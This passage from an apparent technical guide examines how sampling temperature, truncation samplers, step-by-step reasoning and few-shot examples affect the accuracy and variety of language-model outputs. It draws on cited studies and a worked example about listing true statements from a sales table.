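Raising the temperature by half added one category and 9% more combinations, which closed only a fifteenth of the gap in combinations between the model and people. At 2.0 the text was often so garbled that the researchers could not sort it. They tested only one model and one task this way, and measured variety without checking quality. But the result fits the worked example, in which there are soon no repeats left to remove by raising the temperature.

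The gain is so small because the model's distribution is sharp. Suppose one token determines which fact a statement contains, and the model gives the top token a probability of 97% and three valid alternatives 1% each. At T = 1.5 the top token still has a probability of 88%, and at T = 2 it has 77%. Most statements would still contain the same fact, while the higher temperature would already be causing errors at other positions in the sentence.

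A diversity measure based on wording can count incoherent text as variety. Renze and Guven compared GPT-3.5's responses using several measures of text similarity and found that similarity dropped quickly above a temperature of 1.0, the same range in which accuracy dropped. At least some of the apparent variety was incoherent text. A rising diversity score therefore justifies a higher temperature only if the number of distinct correct outputs rises too.

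### When truncation samplers help

Truncation samplers are meant to make high temperatures usable. La Rosa compared four of them (top-p, top-k, min-p and top-nσ) with plain sampling on ten of the models. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. On six models that held their accuracy, none of the four samplers gave a clear benefit at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although the data cannot rule out a true gain of up to 9 points.

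At a temperature of 1.3, all four samplers improved accuracy on every fragile model La Rosa tested. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, averaged over versions stored at different levels of precision.

| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% | 7% |
| Top-p (0.95) | 51% | 46% | 16% |
| Top-k (40) | 51% | 43% | 27% |
| Min-p (0.05) | 51% | 51% | 40% |
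| Top-nσ (1.0) | 51% | 51% | 49% |

Greedy decoding scored 54%, which no sampler beat at any of these temperatures. The samplers recovered accuracy lost at high temperature, and lowering the temperature would have done much the same. In tests on three models at temperatures up to 2.0, top-nσ was the only sampler with which accuracy never fell below half its level at 0.7. The best sampler varied from model to model, and La Rosa tried each sampler at only one setting and does not rank them.

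Some programs apply the temperature before the cutoff and others apply it afterwards, and the order can affect which tokens are kept. With the four probabilities from the worked example, top-p at 0.9 keeps two tokens if it is applied first, but three if a temperature of 2 has already flattened the probabilities. Applying top-p first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 from 16% to 38%. Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens in either order.

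La Rosa measured only accuracy, so none of this shows that truncation allows more variety. A strict cutoff can discard rare valid tokens along with the bad ones, and a sampler that stays accurate at a temperature of 2.0 may do so because few tokens are left to sample from.

The evidence on diversity is disputed, mainly for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and reached the opposite conclusion.

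In the original study, people rated text for quality and diversity. The first version of the paper omitted the ratings for plain sampling, which made up a third of all the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but with twelve tests, some may look significant by chance. After a correction for this, min-p was significantly better only in quality, compared with plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

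The min-p researchers then ran a new human study with longer texts and different settings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it supports the same conclusion. Min-p beat the other samplers mainly at high temperatures, where its ratings were lower than at lower temperatures. Someone who wanted the best text would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage.

The dispute over benchmark scores is about how many settings each side tried. A sampler tested at twenty settings is likely to have a higher best score than one tested at two, even if they are equally good. Schaeffer and colleagues ran four samplers on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six cutoff values for each truncation sampler, and compared the best score each sampler reached in the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt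 format, min-p scored higher on two of twelve models.

The criticism and La Rosa's results are compatible. Min-p can produce usable text at a temperature where plain sampling does not, but its best result may still be no better than what plain sampling achieves at a lower temperature. For factual work, it makes sense to choose the temperature first and add a truncation sampler only if accuracy has already dropped at that temperature.

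### Running a temperature sweep

Models differ so much that a short test on the actual task is more reliable than a general rule. The developer's recommended temperature is a good starting point, but recommendations vary widely. For example, the configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B sets 0.6, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for some models. The procedure below uses one temperature for the whole text, though some methods change it between samples or tokens.

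1. Check that the setting works. Send the same short prompt ten times at 0 and ten times at 1. The outputs at 0 should be almost identical. If they vary as much as those at 1, the interface is probably ignoring the temperature.
2. Keep everything else fixed, including the prompt, the software and the length limit. Switch off truncation samplers explicitly, because some programs apply them by default. The server in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, uses top-k, top-p and min-p unless told otherwise.
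3. Generate the same number of outputs at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, in the format that the real job needs. Test a full list of thirty statements if the job calls for one, since a temperature that is safe for one statement may not be safe for a list.
4. Look for the warning signs described below, and drop any temperature that shows them.
5. Check the remaining outputs for truth and find the distinct correct count at each temperature. Repeat with several batches, because small samples are noisy. With 100 separate outputs at each temperature and an accuracy of about 80%, a difference of less than 11 points could easily be chance.
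6. Choose the temperature with the highest distinct correct count among those that are accurate enough. If two are about equal, take the lower one. If the count is still rising at 1.3 and there are no warning signs, try 1.5.

A list written in a single call needs less randomness than separate calls do, so temperatures of 0 and 0.3 are worth adding to the sweep.

Two warning signs can be measured without knowing the right answers. The share of outputs that hit the length limit rises, and the share that state an answer in the requested form falls. La Rosa flagged a model as fragile if either share changed by at least 20 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, or if accuracy fell by at least 15 points. The two shares alone separated the fragile models from the robust ones in every run of the study.

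It is best to track both the share of outputs that hit the length limit and the share with a properly stated answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU-Pro, the first rose by only 13 points, but the second fell by 31. The change with temperature matters more than the level, because a wordy model can hit the limit at any temperature. OLMo-3-7B hit it in 47% of its outputs at temperature 0.7. A higher limit would have made it possible to distinguish long answers from broken ones.

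For the sales job, a script can count how many lists stop at the length limit and how many of the thirty requested statements it can read. The script should look for complete statements in the agreed format, not just numbers or company names. In the mathematics test, broken text usually contained a number, which the grading program treated as an answer. Neither count can catch a fluent statement with one wrong figure, such as "Company B sells 180 units in all", so a temperature that passes still needs the check for truth in step 5.

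## Choosing between a direct prompt and step-by-step reasoning

When users cannot change a model's temperature, they influence its output mainly through the prompt. One common change is to ask the model to reason before answering. Studies use "chain of thought" to mean three different things, which have different effects on the variety of the output.

| Type | Who sets the steps | What the user gets | Example for the sales table |
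|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | The model, after an instruction to think first | One answer | "Think step by step, then write one true statement" |
| Scripted chain | The user | A list | "Work out the totals, name thirty facts, replace the repeats, then write the statements" |
| Built-in reasoning | The model, because of its training | Whatever the prompt asks for | The direct prompt, sent to a reasoning model |

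Wang and colleagues used a scripted chain of three requests in their chart study. Types of step-by-step reasoning can overlap, since a reasoning model given a scripted chain still does its own reasoning before it answers.

### How reasoning can change the outputs

Reasoning can raise accuracy by breaking a calculation into easier parts. To write "Company B sells 190 units in all" straight away, a model has to add 60, 50 and 80 before it writes the total. If it reasons first, it can write that 60 and 50 make 110, then add 80.

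The drawback is that statements based on the same reasoning can all be wrong at once. Suppose six of the thirty statements depend on Company B's total. If the model works out the total separately for each statement and is wrong 5% of the time, an average of 0.3 of the six are false. If it works out the total once and is wrong 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.12, but a mistake makes all six false.

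The effect on variety depends on where the reasoning leads. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the probability of an answer is

`P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)`

Suppose a model writes one statement per call. If its reasoning starts from a randomly chosen store and ends with the company that leads there, three facts are equally likely and the effective number is 3. If its reasoning instead covers every pattern and ends with the most striking one, the statement might give Company B's higher total 90% of the time and each of two other facts 5% of the time. The effective number is then about 1.5, even though the reasoning covered more facts.

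A scripted chain can be a more direct way to make a list more varied than an instruction to think step by step, because the user can tell the model to look for repeats and replace them.

### Recalling facts with and without reasoning

Reasoning helped even with recalling single facts when Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked two questions in one direction (such as where Oasis played their first gig) and two in the other (such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without reasoning. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it usually answered all four questions correctly.

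| Model | Type of reasoning | Facts known without reasoning | Facts known with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Built-in | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The last column includes facts that a model got right in either mode, so it can't be lower than the column before it. It slightly overstates how well the models did with reasoning, because they got some facts right only without reasoning.

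To see where the gains came from, the researchers checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and tested whether it could supply the missing part without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models with built-in reasoning had failed to recall, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored. The gains were also larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-viewed.

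A model can know more facts because its answers vary more and are sometimes right, or because it reliably gives the right answer. Calderon and colleagues separated these by asking how many of the eight answers to a question were correct. If k of n answers are correct, they estimate the model's chance of a correct answer as p̂ = k/n. The probability of at least m correct answers in a new run is then

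`P(K ≥ m) = Σ_{j=m}^{n} C(n, j) × p̂^j × (1 − p̂)^(n−j)`

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. A question passes the threshold m if this probability is above one half. With seven correct answers out of eight, the chance of at least seven in a new run is 74%, so the question passes the threshold of seven. With six correct answers the chance is 37%, so it fails. In practice, a question passes if the model gave at least m correct answers in the original run.

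Low thresholds measure whether the model can produce the right answer at least occasionally (availability), and high thresholds measure whether it does so nearly every time (robustness). An invented example with four questions shows how the two can diverge.

| | Correct answers out of 8, for each question | At least 1 correct | At least 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
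| Reasoning that makes answers vary | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning that improves recall | 8, 8, 7, 0 | 75% | 75% |

Average accuracy is 50% in both of the first two rows, so it would not reveal the change.

For this analysis, the real data covered 12 of the models, and reasoning raised availability in all of them. It also raised robustness in six models with built-in reasoning, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 families. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, prompted reasoning raised availability but lowered robustness, as a higher temperature might. In GPT-4.1, prompted reasoning modestly raised both.

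The contrast suggests that reliable recall depends on training a model to reason, and that a prompt alone may not provide it. But the model families also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The difference matters most when nobody will check the answers. Higher availability helps a user who can filter eight answers, but a user who reads only one needs robustness.

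### Turning reasoning off

The sales job needs little recall because the figures are in the prompt, so evidence from mathematics, programming and instruction-following is more relevant. Karouzos and colleagues gave the three Olmo 3 Think checkpoints an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered without reasoning first. Accuracy fell on every task for which the researchers report a figure.

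| Task | Loss of accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 20 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 28 |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 32 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 32 |

The researchers print these losses as percentages, which are probably percentage points.

Skipping the reasoning did not bring back the variety that training had removed. The mean embedding distance between answers stayed about the same on most tasks, but rose by 0.025 on IFEval and by 0.046 for stories, about 16% and 14% of the drop from the base model. In mathematics, answers implied one another less often, as judged by a classifier, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a wider range of wrong answers.

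A comparison on the algebra problems supports that explanation. Without reasoning, the Think model was right about 49% of the time, the same as a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. But the checkpoint's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Making a model less accurate does not by itself make its correct answers more varied.

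The test is limited because the Think models had learned to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning section was unlike their training. A model trained to work in both modes might lose less accuracy. The test also compared separate answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects variety within a single list.

### Scripted chains that end in a list

The largest gains in variety came from scripted chains. In the study of fitness products by Deng and colleagues, the usual procedure was to ask the model for ten ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas still in the conversation. The scripted chain had three steps:

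1. Write short titles for ten ideas.
2. Revise the titles to make them bolder and more different from one another.
3. Expand the revised titles into full ideas.

With GPT-4o, 83 sessions of each kind produced 830 ideas. The chain increased the number of categories covered from 23 to 27, out of a possible 28, and the number of different category combinations from 85 to 152. The same number of people produced 196 combinations without the chain.

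The researchers repeated the comparison with two newer models, using 99 sessions of each kind. The rate in the table is the average number of new categories, out of a maximum of three, that each further idea added within a session.

| Model | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, scripted chain | Rate, one at a time | Rate, scripted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 162 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
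| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 135 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 144 | 0.99 | 1.41 |

The chain also had the model write all ten ideas together, which may account for part of the gain. The chain still increased variety when GPT-4o wrote one idea at a time, so the list format doesn't explain the whole effect.

Deng and colleagues suggest that full descriptions keep a model close to its early ideas, and that short titles make it easier for the model to change direction. The instruction to revise then moves it away from its usual choices. A similar procedure did not make people's ideas more varied. They produced 184 combinations, compared with 196 for people who just wrote down their ideas.

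The chain was less reliable at making separate sessions differ. The researchers took the first idea from each of ten sessions and counted the categories they covered. The chain raised the average from 4.2 to 8.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered it from 9.1 to 7.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. People averaged 14.3. A scripted chain is therefore a better choice for someone who wants one varied list than for thirty users who each read only the first item.

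None of these figures measures accuracy. A product idea can be impractical, but not false in the way a statement about sales can be. An instruction to be "bolder" might lead a model to report patterns that aren't in the table, so in a script for factual work, it is better to ask for different facts.

### Reasoning before a single output

A brainstorm has a weaker effect when the user keeps only one result. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked four low-cost models, including GPT-5 Nano and a Claude Haiku model, for the best or most promising response to climate change. They wrote 64 versions of the question and collected 50 one-sentence answers to each version from every model. In a second round, the models brainstormed a diverse set of solutions before answering the same question, and the researchers scored only the final answers.

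The brainstorm made the keywords in the answers more varied and made the models a little less likely to name renewable energy every time. But most answers still left out alternative economic systems, which the models had rarely mentioned before, and clean transport seemed to come up less often. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were sound.

The limited effect makes sense if a model brainstorms ten solutions but then picks the one it usually gives, so the reader never sees the other nine. The questions may have encouraged this by asking for the "best" solution. A prompt that returned all ten solutions would keep more of the variety, but someone would then have to check each one.

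For stories, the effect of reasoning was small and inconsistent. D K and Hatzel used their plot-comparison test on two pairs of models. Reasoning made Qwen3's plots slightly more alike. The automatic judge, this time a small model trained for the task, picked the story from the same version of Qwen3 83.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.8% with it on.

D K and Hatzel report the opposite for OLMo 3.1, where the Think model's stories were less alike than the Instruct model's, but they see little meaningful difference between the two. The scores were only 3.7 points apart, and it isn't entirely clear from the paper which score belongs to which model. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The test used 44 story prompts, and its automatic judge agreed with people on 77% of comparisons.

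### Why the results on variety disagree

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. In the recall test, every question had one right answer, so the drop in variety with built-in reasoning was a sign of success. Gemma 3's wider spread of answers was useful only to someone who could pick out the correct ones. Stories and product ideas have no right answer, so a change in their variety must have another cause.

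The effect of reasoning on variety also depends on the instructions. Reasoning models learn to reason because it improves their answers, and a direct prompt includes no instruction to avoid their most common answer. Deng and colleagues' chain included an instruction to make the ideas different, and it kept all ten. This also explains why a chain can double the number of combinations in one study, while removing the reasoning changes almost nothing in Karouzos and colleagues' study, where the reasoning was never aimed at variety. They did not test whether the same Olmo models would write more varied lists with such a chain.

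For the sales job, this suggests using reasoning for the arithmetic and a script for variety. However, the evidence for each comes from a different task, and no experiment described here measured the number of different true statements with and without a scripted chain.

### When reasoning is always on

With a model that always reasons, such as GPT-6 Astra, adding "think step by step" to the prompt probably changes little, but the user can still decide which steps the model should take and whether to keep a list or a single answer. This choice mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model that produced only 68 combinations of categories when asked for one idea at a time, fewer than the older GPT-4o. The scripted chain more than doubled that number.

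Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, which controls roughly how much they reason before answering. You can raise the effort instead of writing a script, and Calderon and colleagues' comparison of the models' default settings with reasoning switched off gives some reason to expect better accuracy. They did not compare the levels in between, so their results don't show how much effort is enough.

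There is less reason to replace a step-by-step script with higher effort when the aim is variety. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol only at low effort, so their results don't show whether more effort would have widened its range of ideas. Higher effort gives the model more room to compare options, but it doesn't tell the model to return different ones. It may even make the model settle more firmly on a favourite, and Qwen3's stories are slight evidence of this. The direct prompt for the sales job does ask for thirty different statements, so more effort could help the model find and remove repeats, which would be easy to test.

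### Testing a script on the sales table

A fair test gives the same model a direct prompt and a scripted one, and asks for the same number of statements from each. The direct prompt can be the one from the start. After the same six figures, the scripted prompt could continue:

> Work out the total for each company and each store. Write thirty short labels, each naming one fact about the figures, such as "gap in Store 3". Replace any label that names the same fact as another. Then write one true statement for each label. No two statements may mean the same thing.

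The labels serve the same purpose as the short titles in Deng and colleagues' chain. Asking the model to show the labels also lets the user check whether it replaced any repeats, which may be impossible if the model does this in hidden reasoning.

1. Keep the model, temperature, effort setting and length limit the same for both prompts. Set the limit high enough for the scripted prompt, whose output is longer.
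2. Generate at least ten lists with each prompt. Score only the final statements, not the labels or the calculations.
3. Find the average distinct correct count for each prompt.
4. Add up the cost of each call, including any reasoning tokens that the provider charges for but does not show.
5. If the model has an effort setting, run the direct prompt again at a higher level. This shows whether extra reasoning does as well as the script, and at what price.

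A small difference between the two prompts may be due to chance. If the number of distinct correct items per list has a standard deviation of 3, ten lists per prompt are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 2.7. With twenty lists per prompt, the limit is about 1.9.

Suppose the averages come out as follows, at a price of $10 per million output tokens.

| | Direct prompt | Scripted chain |
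|---|---|---|
| True statements out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Distinct correct count | 18 | 22 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost per list | $0.009 | $0.027 |
| Cost per different true statement | $0.0005 | $0.0012 |

The scripted chain does better when both prompts produce the same number of statements, but it costs three times as much. For the same money, the user could run the direct prompt three times and merge the lists. If the merged list contained 25 different true statements, the direct prompt would do better at equal cost. But it would also produce 90 statements to check, 12 of them false, while the scripted list would contain only one false statement. The three direct lists are better value if a program can do the checking, but if a person has to do it, a few minutes of their time would cost far more than the extra tokens.

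It also helps to check why the false statements are false. If several of them repeat the same wrong total, the model miscalculated once and copied the mistake. The user can then work out the five totals in a spreadsheet and put them in both prompts. If the direct prompt is then as accurate as the script, the script was mainly helping with arithmetic, and the user no longer needs it.

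## Adding examples to the prompt

An example in the prompt shows the model what an output should look like, which can be easier than describing it. But one example can influence the output in several ways, which affect accuracy and variety differently.

| What the output picks up from examples | Effect on accuracy | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
| The format | Fewer unreadable outputs | Little |
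| The standard, such as how exact a statement should be | Fewer vague statements | Little |
| The range of acceptable outputs | Little | More, if the examples differ from one another |
| Their content and sentence structure | Errors, if a copied detail doesn't fit the new case | Less |

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured the effect on format separately. They put up to 16 solved GSM8K problems into the prompts of three models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every solution gave its final answer after a row of hash signs. To score the models, the researchers either had a program look for a number in that format or asked the model to state its final number alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

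| Examples | Correct and in the format shown | Correct when asked for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The model needed many examples to adopt the format, and its mathematics did not improve as it did so. With one example and a written instruction about the format, it scored 83.3% on the first measure, higher than with 16 examples and no instruction.

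Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words to test whether models copy from the examples in a prompt. Each prompt defined a word ending for each of "small", "big", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations of size and number, and left the fourth for the model to complete. For "big many wug", the definitions give "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um". Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion did not. Removing the closest example weakened the copying, while removing unrelated lines had little effect.

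People copy examples too. Deng and colleagues cite research in which product developers came up with fewer ideas, and less original ones, when they saw existing products first. In another study they cite, people borrowed from examples even when told not to, so telling a model not to copy may not be enough.

### An example with 150 human statements

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues asked for 30 statements about each of two charts in four bar layouts, with and without an example. The example was a chart with about 150 human statements, and its layout always matched that of the chart to be described. One coder judged the results.

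| Layout of the bars | Accurate | Ambiguous | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 68% → 70% | 15% → 3% | 17% → 27% |
| Overlaid | 80% → 65% | 15% → 5% | 5% → 30% |
| Stacked | 22% → 52% | 18% → 3% | 60% → 45% |
| One above the other | 57% → 73% | 3% → 0% | 40% → 27% |
| Mean | 57% → 65% | 13% → 3% | 30% → 32% |

The mean share of accurate statements rose by eight points because fewer statements were vague. The mean share of false statements did not fall, which suggests that the example showed the model what standard to meet more than it prevented mistakes.

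The researchers also sorted the statements into twelve types of comparison, such as one store across two companies or two stores within one company. The mean number of types per layout rose from 6.25 without the example to 8.25 with it. People's statements covered 10 types, though they probably also wrote more statements per chart.

These differences cannot be credited to the example alone, because the researchers used the best configuration they had found for each condition.

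| | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4V |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 |
| Prompt | Step-by-step | Direct |
| Chart format | Code for ggplot2 | Code for Vega-Lite, plus an image |

Without the example, the model kept confusing the group labels in the stacked layout, for instance by assigning a bar to the wrong company. Giving the model an image of the chart could have fixed this without an example.

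The study's earlier search over configurations includes two cleaner comparisons, in which only the example changed. Adding the example raised the number of accurate statements out of 30 from 21.5 to 24 in one and from 20.5 to 23.5 in the other, again mostly because fewer were ambiguous. Both configurations ranked in the top five with and without the example, so their gains may not be typical. The search provides no evidence that the example made lists less repetitive. The cutoff for the most varied quarter of configurations was 21 groups of statements without the example and 19.5 with it.

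### None, a few or many

Examples help some models and harm others. The next table shows Pushkin and colleagues' results when they asked for the final number, so format does not affect the scores. The ranges cover prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

| Model | No examples | Solutions written by people | The model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 72.0–73.0% | 81.6–83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 84.5–87.6% | 89.4–89.6% |
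| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 78.0–80.2% | 72.8–77.7% |

Mathstral, a mathematics model, lost more than ten points when the examples in the prompt were solutions written by people, but very little when they were its own solutions. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from imitating an unfamiliar style. Llama gained from examples, probably because they led it to reason before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" without any examples did slightly better, at 81.4%.

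Other studies also found larger gains in weaker models. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), examples raised GPT-4o's score by 16% and Llama 2 7B's by 29%, but made little difference to most of the strongest models and reduced Claude 3 Opus's score by 7%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that for strong models, examples mainly fix the output format. Examples can also reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about altered versions of the real world, they lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the world.

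Examples can help much more when the task is unfamiliar. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about images of materials rose from 52% to 74% with 16 examples. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, got noticeably worse.

*HeuriGym* (2025) reports a large gain from demonstrations, but they were not sample answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write a program that planned pickups and deliveries within time limits. The demonstrations were small practice cases, and after each attempt the model saw how its program had performed on them. The score combines yield, the share of test cases with a valid plan, and quality, which measures how close the cost of the valid plans came to an expert's:

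`score = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield)`

| Demonstrations | Rounds of feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 |

Five demonstrations with one round of feedback scored no better than no demonstrations with ten rounds. So the gain depended on repeated feedback, which an ordinary few-shot prompt doesn't provide. The comparison also covers only one model and one problem.

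Many examples make a prompt long, which can itself reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with longer ones retrieved from difficult problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Accuracy returned to about 68% with fewer of the retrieved examples, matched in total length to the random ones.

For the sales job, it makes sense to start without examples and describe the format in words. If the statements are vague or all of one kind, two or three examples are worth testing. More examples are easier to justify when the task is hard to describe or each call can use different ones.

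### Fixed or redrawn on each call

Examples can make the output less varied or more varied. When ChatGPT wrote exam questions in *Beyond the Textual* (2025), the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 58.8% with no examples to 53.3% with one and 47.9% with three. Human-written questions scored 48.0%, so the examples may simply have brought the model's wording closer to that of human writers. *Loong* (2025) found that physics questions generated from examples differed from the examples in wording but were often similar in structure and difficulty.

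In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write search queries for documents. With three queries per document, 42% to 78% of the query pairs from three few-shot methods were paraphrases, compared with 10% from a prompt without examples. One few-shot prompt produced "What is RBA [Results-Based Accountability] and how does it help communities?" and two near-copies. But the prompt without examples also listed different types of query and asked for all the queries in one call. When the researchers changed that prompt to ask for paraphrases, about half the pairs were paraphrases, so the instructions alone could account for much of the difference.

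More examples had the opposite effect when each call used a new random selection. In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions about US railway regulations at a temperature of 1. They drew the examples for each prompt from 147 expert-written questions, and a program removed near-duplicates afterwards.

| Examples per prompt | Different questions from 17,400 calls |
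|---|---|
| 0 | 788 |
| 1 | 1,220 |
| 5 | 2,778 |
| 10 | 3,658 |

Prompts with ten examples produced more than four times as many different questions as prompts with none. The study did not test a fixed set of examples, so its results can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of redrawing them. The program that removed near-duplicates compared pairs of adjacent words, so some of the remaining questions may be rewordings of each other.

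Assigning the model a topic helped even more. When each prompt included a topic from the document and ten examples in a single style, Shahgir and colleagues got 7,140 different questions from 17,622 calls. The questions covered 94% of the topics, compared with 73% for ten random examples without an assigned topic.

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and redrawn examples. GPT-4o wrote 500 emails and 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, and the researchers measured the mean similarity between the outputs' embeddings. Lower similarity means more variety.

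| Method | Emails | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed examples | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| Examples redrawn on each call | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| Several outputs per call | 0.363 | 0.347 |

Redrawing the examples made the emails more varied but the mathematics problems slightly less so. Asking for several outputs in one call worked better for both. Redrawing is therefore worth trying when the job needs separate calls, but a list is the better choice when the job allows one. A single list uses only one set of examples, so that set has to show the whole range.

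### Similar or spread out

When each prompt asks one question, a common method is to choose the examples most similar to that question. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), random examples gave higher accuracy than similar ones on six of seven reasoning datasets, by up to eight points, and the same accuracy on the seventh. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) tested Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* and found that considering variety when selecting examples improved accuracy, particularly in mathematics and programming. Varied examples may also allow shorter prompts. In *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025), the best strategy put variety first and used an average of 2.74 examples per question, while the others used more than six.

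A compromise is to choose examples that are close to the question but unlike one another. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) does this with maximal marginal relevance, which adds one example at a time. Each time, it picks the candidate e with the highest value of

`λ × similarity(e, question) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity(e, any example already chosen)`

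where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much closeness to the question counts.

Those studies measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested spread-out examples for generating text. A small Llama model wrote artificial radiology notes from prompts that each contained five real notes, drawn anew each time from a pool of 50. For one pool, the researchers sorted 5,000 notes into 50 groups by embedding and took a representative note from each. For another, they picked 50 notes at random. They then trained a classifier on each set of artificial notes plus 50 real ones, and tested how well it recognised five medical conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

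| Source of the added notes | Classifier's score | Artificial notes that a clinician recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out examples | 0.94 | 52% |
| Random examples | 0.88 | 56% |
| No examples | 0.90 | 96% |
| Real notes only | 0.98 | – |

Random examples were enough to make the notes look real, but only the spread-out examples made them more useful for training than notes written without examples. Some of that advantage may have come from the real notes in the training data. With spread-out examples, these were the same 50 representative notes used in the prompts, so the classifier also learned from them directly.

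The following case shows how similar examples could affect the sales job. Suppose the prompt contains three examples about the sales of Companies C and D:

> Company C sells more in Store 2 than in Store 1.
> Company C sells more in Store 3 than in Store 1.
> Company D sells more in Store 3 than in Store 2.

All three examples compare two stores within one company. The sales table for Companies A and B allows fifteen comparisons between two figures, but only six are of this kind. If the model made only this kind of comparison, at least 24 of its 30 statements would be repeats or errors.

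In practice, a model would probably follow the pattern only sometimes. The next table assumes thirty separate calls and twenty facts the model might state. With the three similar examples, four fifths of the true statements are store comparisons within a company. In the other two rows, the true statements are spread evenly over all twenty facts.

| Examples | True statements | Distinct correct count, on average |
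|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 14.1 |
| Three store comparisons | 95% | 10.6 |
| Three of different kinds, redrawn on each call | 95% | 15.4 |

The similar examples raise accuracy by 15 points but reduce the number of different facts by more than three. A better set would include a total, a comparison between companies, and a pattern, such as "Company C sells most in the store where Company D sells least". The example table should still have the same layout as the real one, so that only the kind of statement varies.

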